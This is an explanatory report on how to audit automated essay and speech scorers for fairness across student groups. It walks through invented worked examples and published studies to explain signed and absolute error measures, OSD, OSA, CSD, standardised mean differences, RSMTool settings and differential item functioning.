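# Fairness metrics for predictive models in education, and why tests of the same scorer disagree

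## What a fairness test of an educational model compares

Schools, universities and testing companies use statistical models to mark students' work and predict how they will perform. A fairness test compares how such a model treats different groups of students, such as speakers of different first languages or students with and without a disability. Whoever runs the test acts as an auditor.

The models are of two kinds, scorers and predictors. A scorer assigns a score to an essay, a written answer or a recording of speech. A predictor estimates whether something will happen to a student, such as failing a course or dropping out. An auditor can check a predictor against what eventually happened to the student, but no later event shows what score an essay deserved. Auditors therefore usually compare a scorer's score with the one a trained human rater gave the same essay.

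Older scorers work from measured features. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) audited a speech scorer at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation. The scorer computed 77 features of each recording, covering pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary. It combined them into a single score using a regression, a formula that weights the features to match human scores as closely as possible. Newer scorers are often language models. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 human-scored essays. The model received the scoring rubric, the topic and the essay, and returned a score between 0 and 5 in half-point steps. Both scorers were trained on human scores, so both can reproduce the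 raters' mistakes.

### Scores, errors and groups

H is the human score for a response, and S is the system score, which the model gave to the same response. The scoring error is S − H, so a positive error is over-scoring and a negative error is under-scoring. A prompt is the essay topic or speaking task that a student answers. This report uses "instruction" for the text given to a language model, which computer scientists also call a prompt. The reference group is the group against which an auditor compares the others. Loukina and colleagues compared speakers of six languages and used Spanish speakers as the reference group. A different choice would have shifted every figure in their comparison by the same amount, leaving the differences between groups unchanged.

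Here are six invented essays on a scale of 1 to 5, with group A as the reference group.

| Essay | Prompt | Group | Human score (H) | System score (S) | Scoring error (S − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should cities ban cars? | A | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Should cities ban cars? | A | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Is it better to study alone? | A | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Should cities ban cars? | B | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
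| 5 | Is it better to study alone? | B | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 6 | Is it better to study alone? | B | 2 | 3.0 | +1.0 |

The system scores average 3.67 for group A and 2.83 for group B. Someone who saw only that column would find group B 0.83 points behind and might suspect the scorer of marking it down. But the human raters put group B further behind still, by 1.33 points. Measured against them, the scorer over-scored group B by half a point on average, while its errors for group A cancelled out. The arithmetic holds for any scorer and any two groups:

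gap in S = gap in H + gap in (S − H)

−0.83 = −1.33 + 0.50

The scorer adds only the last term. The gap in H was there before the model read a word.

### Fairness as measuring the right skill

Whether the gap in H is a problem depends on what "fair" means. Educational measurement defines fairness in terms of the construct, the set of knowledge and skills that a test is meant to measure. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, call a test fair when differences in scores come only from differences in those skills. Anything else that affects scores is "construct-irrelevant".

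Two of their examples illustrate the difference between an allowable advantage and an unfair one. On a test of English comprehension, students whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage over other students. This is allowable because reading the alphabet is part of reading English. Monitor resolution can also affect scores on some tests, but it has nothing to do with English, so a fair administration gives everyone similar monitors. An auditor can't tell the two kinds of advantage apart from group membership alone and has to know what the test is for.

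The main professional code is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American associations last issued it in 2014, and a joint committee has been revising it. Under its chapter on fairness, test makers should minimise construct-irrelevant variance throughout the testing process. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) describe how the profession now reads the code in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, a chapter in the fifth edition of the field's reference handbook, *Educational Measurement*. They list four views of fairness in the *Standards*: equitable treatment during testing, access to the construct, absence of measurement bias, and valid interpretation and use of the scores. Comparing S with H is mostly relevant to measurement bias. A scorer could agree perfectly with its raters while the test failed on the other three,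 for instance because a student with a disability never got the extra time needed to show the skill.

Rebecca Zwick wrote the handbook's chapter on fairness theory. According to Rodriguez and Thurlow's summary, she thinks fairness should be argued as part of the case for a test's validity, with documented evidence for each intended use of the scores. On that view, a fairness statistic is one piece of evidence among others, and no value of it can show that a scorer is fair for every purpose.

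Rodriguez and Thurlow themselves raise an objection to the whole construct-based approach, which is that somebody chose the construct. They argue that much of the American curriculum rests on middle-class, Eurocentric ideas of what people should know, so a test can measure its declared construct faithfully and still exclude knowledge that some students have. I don't think any comparison of S with H could detect this, since the raters and the scorer follow the same rubric.

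### Why a gap in averages is not enough

In 2019 critics asked the University of California to drop admissions tests, partly because average scores differed between racial and ethnic groups. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three associations that produce the *Standards*, replied that this argument confuses correlation with cause. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) attributes the gaps to unequal schooling and compares blaming the test to blaming a thermometer for global warming. NCME has an interest in testing, and its comparison assumes that the instrument reads correctly, which is the point in dispute. The passage it quotes from the *Standards* is more careful. It says that group differences do not in themselves show bias, but "should trigger heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias".

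A gap between groups can also be reason enough to abandon a test without any finding of bias. Rodriguez and Thurlow imagine a diagnostic reading test that selects 80% to 90% of students of colour for remedial teaching, but only 10% of White students. They would not use it, whatever its technical quality. Their judgement is about the test's consequences and doesn't show whether any answers were scored wrongly.

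The essays Gayed used show how large a score gap between groups can be without bias in the scorer. They come from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. Human raters put 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the top of three bands, against 17.1% of the Japanese speakers'. The people who sit the test in different countries are not equally proficient, and Gayed treats the difference as mostly real. A scorer that matched every human rating would reproduce the gap exactly. A scorer with equal averages for both groups would have to over-score Japanese speakers, under-score German speakers, or do some of each. Even random scores would give the two groups nearly equal averages.

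So auditors compare the scorer's results with the human raters', and on that comparison the two groups look much more alike. Gayed's scorer chose the same band as the raters for 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers', and all 11 languages fell between 75.6% and 79.8%. But these percentages don't measure the direction of the errors, so they would be the same if every error were too high for one group and too low for the other.

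Even a clear gap in S − H is only a reason to investigate further, and Madnani and colleagues, who built a free tool for such audits, treat its output that way. The gap may arise because the scorer leaves out part of the construct. The speech scorer at ETS, for example, had no features for the content of an answer, although the human raters judged content too. If one group tended to say more interesting things in plainer English, the scorer would under-score that group even though everything it measured was relevant.

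### How large a gap is, and how sure

Audit results come with a handful of statistics, and the six essays are few enough to compute them by hand.

Variance measures how widely the scoring errors spread around their average. R squared, or variance explained, is the share of that spread that group membership accounts for. In the table, the squared distances of the six errors from their common average of 0.25 add up to 1.375. Measured from each group's own average, they add up to 1.0. R squared is therefore 1 − 1.0/1.375, or 0.27. R squared has no sign, so it cannot show which group gains. Values from real audits tend to be far smaller. In the ETS speech scorer, for example, first language explained 1.7% of the variance in S − H.

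A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if group membership made no difference. There are 20 ways to assign the six errors to two groups of three, and 10 of them produce a gap of half a point or more in either direction, so p = 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference between the groups. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p falls below 0.05 or, more strictly, 0.01.

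An effect size measures the size of the gap, regardless of the number of essays. The half-point gap is itself an effect size. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the errors within each group, which is also half a point here, gives 1.0. A gap of one standard deviation would be alarming if it held up in a larger sample.

The two statistics can also disagree in a large sample. Across 12,100 essays, Gayed found that accuracy within each band varied with first language (p < 0.001 in every band). The effect size, Cramér's V, was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. Gayed calls that modest, but in the middle band it corresponds to 63.6% correct for German speakers and 91.9% for Japanese speakers, a gap few students would consider modest. It is therefore useful to check the raw figures as well as the standardised one.

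A confidence interval gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. If auditors repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true gap. For the invented essays, the interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +1.6 points, so the scorer might be over-scoring group B relative to group A by about a point and a half, or under-scoring it by about half a point. The interval includes zero, but it is too wide to show that the scorer is fair.

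### One scorer, two answers

Two essays in the table have a human score of 3. The scorer gave the one from group A a 3.5 and the one from group B a 3. Group B comes out ahead over all six essays, but group A comes out ahead at 3, the only human score the groups share.

The reversal in the six essays could be an accident, but Loukina and colleagues found the same kind in 6,768 spoken responses, scored from 1 to 4. The scorer's average error was 0.11 points lower for German speakers than for Spanish speakers overall, but 0.16 points higher among speakers with the same human score. For Japanese speakers, the overall comparison with Spanish speakers showed no significant difference, while the same-score comparison put them 0.33 points lower. An auditor who ran only the overall comparison would pass the scorer on its treatment of Japanese speakers, while one who ran only the same-score comparison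 would fail it, even though both used the same recordings, system scores and human scores.

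## Measuring the direction and the size of scoring errors

Both of those comparisons start from the scoring error, S − H. An auditor's choice of what to measure about the errors can reverse the conclusion, even before the auditor decides whether to hold the human score fixed. Some measures keep the signs of the errors and show their direction, while others drop the signs and show only their size. Here are eight more invented essays, four from each group, on which the two kinds of measure disagree.

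| Group | Human scores (H) | System scores (S) | Scoring errors (S − H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 4, 3 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |

The raters gave both groups the same scores, so the gap in H is zero and any difference between the groups comes from the scorer.

### Averages that keep the sign

The simplest measure of direction is a group's mean signed error, the sum of its scoring errors divided by its number of essays:

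mean signed error = Σ(S − H) / n

For group A this is (1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0, and for group B it is +0.5. On average, the scorer over-scores group B by half a point and neither over-scores nor under-scores group A.

For more detail, an auditor can calculate the shares of students over-scored and under-scored by counting the essays with positive errors and those with negative errors, then dividing each count by the size of the group. The scorer over-scored half the students in group A and under-scored the other half, while it over-scored everyone in group B.

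These shares need a tolerance when the scorer gives unrounded scores, because almost no essay then has an error of exactly zero. A system score of 3.02 against a human score of 3 would count as over-scoring. An auditor can round the system scores first or count only errors of at least, say, half a point, but should publish the choice because it can change the shares considerably. The shares also don't reflect the size of each error, so auditors should report them alongside the mean error.

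### Averages that drop the sign

The mean absolute error treats +1 and −1 alike, as errors of one point:

mean absolute error = Σ|S − H| / n

The mean absolute error is 1.0 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The mean absolute error difference (MAED) is one group's mean absolute error minus the other's, here 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5. An auditor has to state the order of subtraction because reversing it flips the sign.

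Squaring the errors also removes the signs, and it gives large errors more weight. The mean squared error is 1.0 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Absolute and squared error can also disagree. Suppose four scores in one group are each off by half a point, while in another group one score is off by two points and three are correct. Both groups have a mean absolute error of 0.5, so the MAED is zero, but their mean squared errors are 0.25 and 1.0. Squared error suits an audit in which one large error does more harm than several small ones.

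The scorer's errors are larger for group A on both measures of size, even though the measures of direction showed no problem with that group's scores.

### Where group A's errors went

The disagreement comes from cancellation. Let O be the total number of points by which the scorer over-scored members of a group, divided by the number of essays in the group, and let U be the same figure for under-scoring. Then

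mean signed error = O − U

mean absolute error = O + U

Groups A and B both have O = 0.5, but U is 0.5 for group A and 0 for group B. The signed average, O − U, is 0 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The absolute average, O + U, is 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B, so by this measure group A's errors are twice as large as group B's. An auditor who has both averages can calculate O as half their sum, and U by subtracting the signed average from the absolute average and halving the result.

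The errors cancel only in the average. Suppose the pass mark is 3. In group A, the student with a human score of 2 now passes with a 3, and one with a human score of 3 now fails with a 2. Three of the four pass under either set of scores, but they aren't the same three. In group B nobody's result changes, because the one student below the pass mark rises only to 2.5. With a pass mark of 2.5, that student would pass too.

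Something similar can happen on a real test. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) mentions a test question on which the average system and human scores differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. Yet when measured against the "true" score (the average that many raters would give), the system scores had only a quarter less error than giving every student the average score would. The usual agreement statistic for the question was high, at 0.86, so this isn't a plain case of errors cancelling out, but it does show that matching averages are poor evidence of accurate scores.

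### What the sign of MAED means

The MAED is (O + U for group A) − (O + U for group B). A positive value means that group A's errors are larger, which could be because the scorer over-scored that group more or because it under-scored it more.

If every error in group B changes from +0.5 to −0.5, all four students in the group lose half a point instead of gaining it, but the MAED is still +0.5. The sign of the MAED therefore shows which group has the larger errors, not which group gained from them.

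Published audits sometimes infer the direction of scoring errors from mean absolute error, which measures only their size. In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) tested nine scorers on American school essays and subtracted the less privileged group's mean absolute error from the privileged group's. They define a positive result as a bias "towards the privileged group", but when discussing their results they take it as a sign that a scorer tends to favour the less privileged group. Neither reading follows from the formula, because a positive result means only that the errors were larger on average for the privileged group. One could reasonably say that a scorer serves a group worse when its errors for that group are larger, whether the scores are too high or too low, but "favour" suggests higher scores.

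For example, they report that a neural network called SKIPFLOW-LSTM had an MAED for economic status of −0.512 on the first essay prompt. This means that, on a scale of 1 to 6, its scores were off by about half a point more, on average, for economically disadvantaged students than for others. The disadvantaged students gained if those errors were mostly over-scores and lost if they were mostly under-scores, and each group's mean signed error would show which happened.

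### One number for many groups: OSD and OSA

With six first languages, there are 15 pairs of groups to compare. Loukina and colleagues proposed two summary measures that take in all the groups at once. Each is the R squared of a regression on group membership. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) counts both among the field's standard fairness metrics.

The overall score difference (OSD) measures direction. The auditor fits a regression with the signed error as the outcome and group as the only predictor:

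S − H = a + b(group) + remainder

Here a is the mean signed error of the reference group, and b is the difference between each remaining group's mean and a. For the eight essays, the squared differences between the errors and their overall mean of 0.25 add up to 4.5. The squared differences between the errors and their own group's mean add up to 4. The OSD is therefore 1 − 4/4.5, or 0.11.

The overall score accuracy (OSA) comes from the same regression with (S − H)² as the outcome. A larger value means less equal accuracy, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. Every squared error in group A is 1 and every one in group B is 0.25, so knowing the group is enough to predict the squared error exactly, and the OSA is 1.0, the highest possible value. (The conditional score difference, or CSD, adds the human score to the first regression.)

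OSA partly reflects consistent over- or under-scoring, because a group's mean squared error equals the square of its mean signed error plus the variance of its errors around that mean. Group B's mean squared error of 0.25 comes entirely from its mean signed error, while group A's 1.0 comes entirely from variance. If a scorer over-scores one group heavily and uniformly, both OSD and OSA will rise.

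For the ETS speech scorer, first language explained 1.7% of the variance in signed error but only 0.2% of the variance in squared error. The scorer was about equally accurate for all six languages, but the direction of its errors varied by language. Compared with Spanish speakers, the average signed error was 0.09 points higher for Chinese speakers, 0.06 higher for Arabic and Korean speakers, and 0.11 lower for German speakers. The widest gap was 0.2 points, between Chinese and German speakers.

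### What RSMTool computes

Most auditors won't need to program these regressions. The free audit tool from ETS, RSMTool, accepts scores from any scorer through its rsmeval command. The auditor prepares a file with one row per response, containing an identifier, S, H and the student's groups. A short configuration file lists the column names and the scale's lowest and highest scores. The program returns a report and a set of tables.

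The program's code is public, and it answers several questions that a summary of the metrics leaves open. Loukina, Biggs and Madnani, in *Source code for rsmtool.fairness_utils*, subtract H from S, square the result, and regress each version on group. As the OSD and OSA they report adjusted R squared, which makes an allowance for the share that any grouping would explain by chance. With n essays and k groups,

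adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k)

For the eight essays, adjustment lowers the OSD from 0.11 to −0.04. A negative value means that the groups explain less than the same number of random groups typically would. An F-test of the whole regression gives a p-value of 0.42. The direction measures show a half-point gap, but eight essays are too few to distinguish it from chance. If the same pattern held over 200 essays, the adjusted OSD would be 0.107, with p below 0.001.

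The code uses the largest group as the reference unless the auditor names another, and it breaks ties alphabetically. In the example, group A is the reference, with a mean error of 0, and group B's estimate is +0.5. If group B were the reference, group A's estimate would be −0.5, and a reader who saw only that figure might think the scorer under-scored group A, even though group A's mean error is 0. The auditor can calculate a group's own mean error by adding its estimate to the reference group's mean error, which is listed in the output as the intercept. The choice of reference does not affect R squared.

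A few other details can catch an auditor out:

- By default, RSMTool drops every response with a human or system score of 0. On many scales 0 is a real score. In the Texas state tests, for example, a student can write a valid essay with a controlling idea and still earn 0 for it. The setting "exclude_zero_scores" has to be false for such essays to count.
- The program trims system scores that fall outside the scale. With the default tolerance, a 7.2 on a scale of 1 to 6 becomes 6.4998, which shrinks the largest errors before the fairness analysis begins.
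- RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the page that defines the statistics, describes OSD as the variance explained in "absolute error". The code uses the signed error. Someone who followed the description literally would get 1.0 for the eight essays, where the correct value before adjustment is 0.11.
- The regressions treat responses as independent. The ETS speakers each answered up to six questions, so Loukina and colleagues checked whether errors clustered by speaker and found that they didn't. Where errors do cluster, the p-values will usually be too small, and the auditor needs a mixed model, a regression that allows for several responses from one person.

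The fairness function doesn't compute MAED or the shares of students over-scored and under-scored. A spreadsheet is enough for those.

### The standardised mean difference and its alarm line

Testing organisations have relied longer on the standardised mean difference (SMD), which expresses the gap between S and H in standard deviations so that auditors can compare tests with different scales. For a group, the current procedure has three steps. The auditor first converts each human score to a z-score, by subtracting the mean of all the human scores in the sample and dividing by their standard deviation. The system scores go through the same conversion with their own mean and standard deviation. The SMD is the average, within the group, of the system z-score minus the human z-score:

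group SMD = mean of [(S − mean S)/SD of S − (H − mean H)/SD of H]

Loukina and colleagues treat a group SMD above 0.1, in either direction, as a reason for further evaluation. They attribute this threshold to *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer. The framework gives guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scoring complements human scoring. Madnani and colleagues trace it to the evaluation of e-rater, the ETS essay scorer. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between e-rater's average scores and human raters' for some demographic groups on the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions.

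The framework covers much more than one threshold. It has five areas of evidence, the last of which is the consequences of using the scores, including effects on groups. Researchers still use it. For example, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, organises its discussion around the five areas.

The framework's limit is looser for a whole sample of students, at 0.15. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes the use of that limit on the state's reading and writing tests, which produced 9.7 million written responses that spring. The scoring engine alone determined the score for about 72% of them. This is a heavier use of automated scoring than the 2012 guidelines addressed, since they dealt with engines that worked alongside human raters.

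Both limits are conventions, and 0.1 does not mark a point at which the effect on students changes. Until version 7, RSMTool computed group SMDs with a method attributed to the 2012 framework, but dropped it because the results were very sensitive to how the scores were distributed. Other formulas divide the difference between average S and average H by the standard deviation of the human scores or, as in Texas, by a pooled standard deviation. An SMD of 0.1 can therefore mean different things in two audits, so a report should give the formula.

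### What standardising hides

In the eight essays, the human scores average 3. The system scores average 3.25, with a standard deviation of 0.80. Group A's system scores average 3, which is 0.31 standard deviations below the system mean, while its human scores average the same as the human mean. Its SMD is therefore −0.31, and group B's is +0.31. Both are well past the alarm line, and group A appears under-scored even though its mean signed error is zero. If the auditor instead divided each group's mean signed error by the standard deviation of the human scores, the SMDs would be 0 for group A and +0.66 for group B.

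The z-scores remove any error that all groups share, so a scorer that gave every student one point too many would have an SMD of zero for every group. Group SMDs weighted by group size always average to zero over the whole sample, so if one group's SMD is positive, another's must be negative. The SMD shows whether the scorer treats a group better or worse than the rest of the sample, while the mean signed error shows whether the group's scores are too high or too low.

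Standardising also hides differences in spread. In the ETS speech scorer, German and Spanish speakers had similar SMDs (+0.08 and +0.06), but the average error in points was 0.11 lower for German speakers. Japanese speakers had an SMD of −0.26, the only one of the six past the threshold, but their average error in points didn't differ significantly from that of Spanish speakers.

A rough calculation from the published figures accounts for both results. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. The system scores came from a regression, whose predictions vary less than the scores they predict. Since the system and human scores correlated at 0.71, the standard deviation of the system scores should be about 0.71 times that of the human scores, or 0.53 points. The raters put German speakers 0.6 points above the average of the whole sample, or 0.79 human standard deviations.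 An SMD of +0.08 means that the scorer put them 0.87 system standard deviations above average, which is only about 0.46 points. The scorer therefore increased German speakers' lead in standard deviations but reduced it in points. For Japanese speakers, the same calculation converts an SMD of −0.26 into an average error almost identical to the whole sample's.

The right figure to use depends on which scores students receive. Many testing programmes rescale the system scores to match the mean and spread of the human scores before reporting them. The group SMD is then close to the gap that students experience, in units of the human standard deviation. If a programme reports the system scores without rescaling, the SMD describes scores that no student received. An auditor should find out which version students receive and compute the mean error and the OSD on it.

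### A test of GPT-4o

*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a study can miss the scoring error altogether. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for the Learning Agency, an American education organisation. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by American middle and high school students. GPT-4o scored roughly 5,200 that the team had kept out of the public release so that the model could not have seen them in training. The prompt contained a rubric, a sample essay for each score from 1 to 6, and the percentage of essays that had received each score.

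Most of the tests compared the average scores that GPT-4o gave to different groups. Cohen's d is the gap in standard deviations.

| Groups compared | Gap in GPT-4o's scores (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Black and Asian/Pacific Islander students | 0.71 |
| Economically disadvantaged students and others | 0.38 |
| English language learners and others | 0.34 |
| Male and female students | 0.08 |

All four gaps were statistically significant, but Burleigh and colleagues counted a gap as practically significant only if it was at least 0.5. Only the first gap met that threshold, with Black students receiving the lower scores. Race and ethnicity together explained 2.4% of the variance in GPT-4o's scores. The researchers concluded that demographic bias was minimal.

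These figures can't support that conclusion or the opposite one, because they measure only gaps in S. Burleigh and colleagues point out that the human raters also gave Black students lower scores than Asian and Pacific Islander students. The 2.4% is an R squared with S as the outcome. Using S − H as the outcome instead would have given the OSD, and the team had the human scores to do this.

A further analysis comes closer because it compares GPT-4o's average with the human average within each group. The two differed significantly for every group except American Indian/Alaskan Native and Asian/Pacific Islander students. Burleigh and colleagues describe all the differences as small or negligible, but their threshold of 0.5 is five times the usual threshold for flagging a group SMD. The comparison is rough because the two statistics may divide by different standard deviations. Still, a difference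 that is "small" by Cohen's standard can be large enough to call for investigation under the testing industry's standard.

None of these tests measured the size of the errors, which were probably large for some students. GPT-4o gave more 3s and 4s than the raters did, and never gave a 6. The raters had given a 6 to 0.61% of all essays, which would be about 32 in a set of 5,200, and GPT-4o must have scored each of them at least a point too low. Scores bunched in the middle tend to be too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones. In a group with both kinds of essay, these errors can cancel, as they do in group A. The mean absolute error for each group would reveal them, and so would the OSA if the groups differed.

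Burleigh and colleagues write that researchers "can't rely on mean differences alone" when a model's scores vary so little. To find out whether GPT-4o adds its own bias, they suggest comparing its scores for Black and Asian students who wrote equally good essays.

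## Comparing students who received the same human score

To compare students who wrote equally good essays, an auditor needs a measure of essay quality, usually the human score. The auditor compares the scorer's errors for two groups among the essays that raters gave a 2, then among those they gave a 3, and so on up the scale. The conditional score difference (CSD) summarizes these comparisons in one number, the variance in signed error that group membership explains beyond what the human score explains.

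### Computing the CSD

The method comes from Loukina and colleagues. To show how it works, here again are the scoring errors for the six essays about cars and studying alone, sorted by human score.

| Human score | Errors in group A | Errors in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | +0.5, +1.0 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, −0.5 | none |

The auditor fits two regressions and compares them:

1. The first regression predicts the error from the human score alone. Its prediction is the average error at each score: +0.75 at 2, +0.25 at 3 and −0.25 at 4. The squared distances between the errors and these predictions add up to 0.375. Around the common average they added up to 1.375, so R squared is 1 − 0.375/1.375, or 0.727.
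2. The second regression adds group. It puts group B's errors 0.5 points below group A's at the same human score. The squared distances now add up to 0.25, and R squared rises to 0.818.
3. The CSD is the rise in R squared, 0.818 − 0.727 = 0.091.
4. An analysis of variance tests whether chance could easily produce that rise. Adding group removed 0.125 from the sum of squared distances. The 0.25 that remains, divided by two (six essays minus the four quantities estimated), is also 0.125. The ratio of the two figures, F, is therefore 1, which gives p = 0.42.

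RSMTool reports the rise in adjusted R squared, which is zero here. The CSD doesn't show the direction of a difference, so an auditor also has to read the estimate for each group. Group B's estimate is −0.5 in this comparison but +0.5 in the overall one, because the raters gave the two groups different ranges of scores.

In the ETS speech scorer, first language explained an extra 6.2% of the variance in signed error, compared with 1.7% in the overall comparison. Besides the gaps for German and Japanese speakers, Chinese speakers received machine scores 0.10 points lower than Spanish speakers with the same human score, and Korean speakers 0.11 points lower. Both groups had been slightly ahead in the overall comparison.

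*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, a recent study of French certification essays, uses the CSD. None of its eight scorers showed bias by language, gender or task over the whole collection of 27,683 essays. But one scorer had a CSD of 0.11 for language among the 791 essays on which two raters had disagreed by two levels. The study calls this a small bias, although 0.11 is nearly twice the ETS figure. The human scores of these essays are also the least certain, so matching students on them is least reliable here.

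### Score levels as categories

The first regression in the example estimated a separate average error for each human score. The RSMTool code by Loukina and colleagues does the same by treating the human score as a set of categories. Entering the score as a number instead fits a straight line, which assumes that the average error changes by the same amount with every extra point.

That assumption can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a scorer matches the human score up to 4 but gives a 4 to every essay the raters scored 5. The raters gave group A scores of 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and group B scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Essays with the same human score get the same machine score in both groups, so the regression with categories gives a gap of zero. The regression with a straight line makes no adjustment for human score, because both groups average 3.5. It puts group B 0.17 points ahead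 because group A has more 5s, which the scorer lowers to 4s.

When human scores are treated as categories, a score level found in only one group contributes nothing to the estimated gap. In the six-essay example, the whole estimate of −0.5 comes from the two essays with a human score of 3. A straight line would use all six, but only by assuming that its trend holds at scores where one of the groups has no essays. Half points make the problem with categories worse because they nearly double the number of categories. An auditor should therefore publish the number of responses from each group at each human score, since a large total can hide small counts at particular scores. In the ETS test data, for example, raters gave a 4 to about 460 responses from German speakers but only about 23 from Japanese speakers.

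### Gaps that change with the score

The second regression gives each group one estimate, averaged over all the human scores. In the invented results below, each group has 50 essays at each score, and the scorer pulls group B's scores towards the middle.

| Human score | Mean error, group A | Mean error, group B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

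The average gap and the CSD are both zero, but the scorer gives weak writers in group B 0.4 points more than equally rated writers in group A, and strong writers in group B 0.4 points less. If a university requires a score of 4 for admission, group B loses places because of the scorer.

The average gap also depends on who takes the test. If each group instead had 90 essays with a human score of 2, 50 with a 3 and 10 with a 4, the same scorer's average gap would be +0.21 in group B's favour. An auditor who tested the scorer on weaker students would therefore report that it favoured group B, while one who used stronger students would report the opposite.

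An interaction term allows the gap to change with the human score:

S − H = a + b(group) + c(H) + d(group × H) + remainder

Here d is the change in the gap for each extra point of human score, or −0.4 in the example. The auditor tests it as they test the CSD, by comparing regressions with and without the interaction term. If the errors within each cell of the table had a standard deviation of half a point, the interaction would explain a further 8.8% of the variance in signed error, with p far below 0.001. A straight-line interaction can miss a gap that rises and then falls, so estimating a separate gap at each score is safer when there are enough essays.

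RSMTool doesn't fit an interaction, but its report notebook, *Additional fairness analyses*, draws a plot that can reveal one. The plot has a line for each group, showing its average system score at each human score. Parallel lines mean the gap between groups is constant. In the example, the lines would cross at a human score of 3. If the auditor sets a minimum group size, the plot omits smaller groups, but the regressions still include them.

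### Differential item functioning

Test makers have compared matched students for decades, since long before automated scoring was common. They look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when equally able students from different groups have different chances of doing well on a test question, or "item". Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, separate DIF from "impact", which is a real difference in ability between groups.

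One standard method, which Swaminathan and Rogers introduced in 1990, is a close relative of the CSD. For a question with right and wrong answers, it uses a logistic regression:

log odds of a correct answer = a + b(group) + c(test score) + d(group × test score)

If b differs from zero and d doesn't, the question is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability, which is uniform DIF. If d differs from zero, the disadvantage varies with ability, which is non-uniform DIF. The CSD corresponds to a test for uniform DIF, so it misses the crossing pattern in the table.

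A DIF study usually matches students on the total test score, the score on the other questions, or an ability estimate from a statistical model. The CSD matches them on the human score for the same response that the scorer marked, so it treats the raters' judgement as correct. A DIF analysis can test the raters too. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) suggests running one on the human scores first, then on the machine scores, and comparing the results. However, most published audits report only the standardised mean difference, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024).

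Whichever score is used to match students, the analyst has to assume that something is unbiased. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions, of which three work equally well for both groups and two favour one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth question is neutral and measures the others against it, the fifth looks fair only because it was assumed to be, and the three neutral questions appear biased by 0.8 in the other direction. Both accounts fit the students' answers equally well, so more data of the same kind could not show which is right. A CSD analysis relies on the human score in the same way, by assuming that it is neutral and using it as the reference.

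For this reason, Wallin and Huang treat a flag as a prompt to inspect the question's content, not as proof of bias. RSMTool's notebook goes further and says that a conditional gap indicates "differential treatment" by the scoring model. That interpretation holds only if students with the same human score have the same skill.

Loukina and colleagues looked for the source of a gap by repeating the regression with each of the speech scorer's 77 features as the outcome, an approach known as differential feature functioning. At the same human score, first language explained from less than 0.1% to 11% of the variance, depending on the feature. They removed every feature above 3%, which left 34, and retrained the scorer. Its CSD fell from 6.2% to 3.0%, and its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

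### DIF in a speech scorer

*Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022) applied DIF testing to a scorer built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The study used 9,505 responses from children in grades 2 and 3 to one speaking question from ELPA21, an English test shared by a group of American states. Google's speech service transcribed the recordings, and BERT scored the transcripts 0, 1 or 2. It matched the human score on 89% of the responses in the test set.

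The researchers fitted an item response model, which describes a question by how difficult it is and how sharply it separates weaker students from stronger ones. They then tested whether either property differed between boys and girls, or between Spanish speakers and speakers of six other home languages. After they corrected for running 14 tests, no difference was significant.

That result is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. Five of the 14 p-values were below 0.05 before the correction. The smallest, 0.0025 for the question's difficulty for Vietnamese speakers, was above its threshold of 0.0018. The thresholds correspond to a false discovery rate of 2.5%, and at the more common 5% this difference would have been significant. The question was also easy to score. The median answer lasted less than five seconds, and 77% of children earned full marks. Kwako and colleagues expected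 that longer answers and older students might show more bias.

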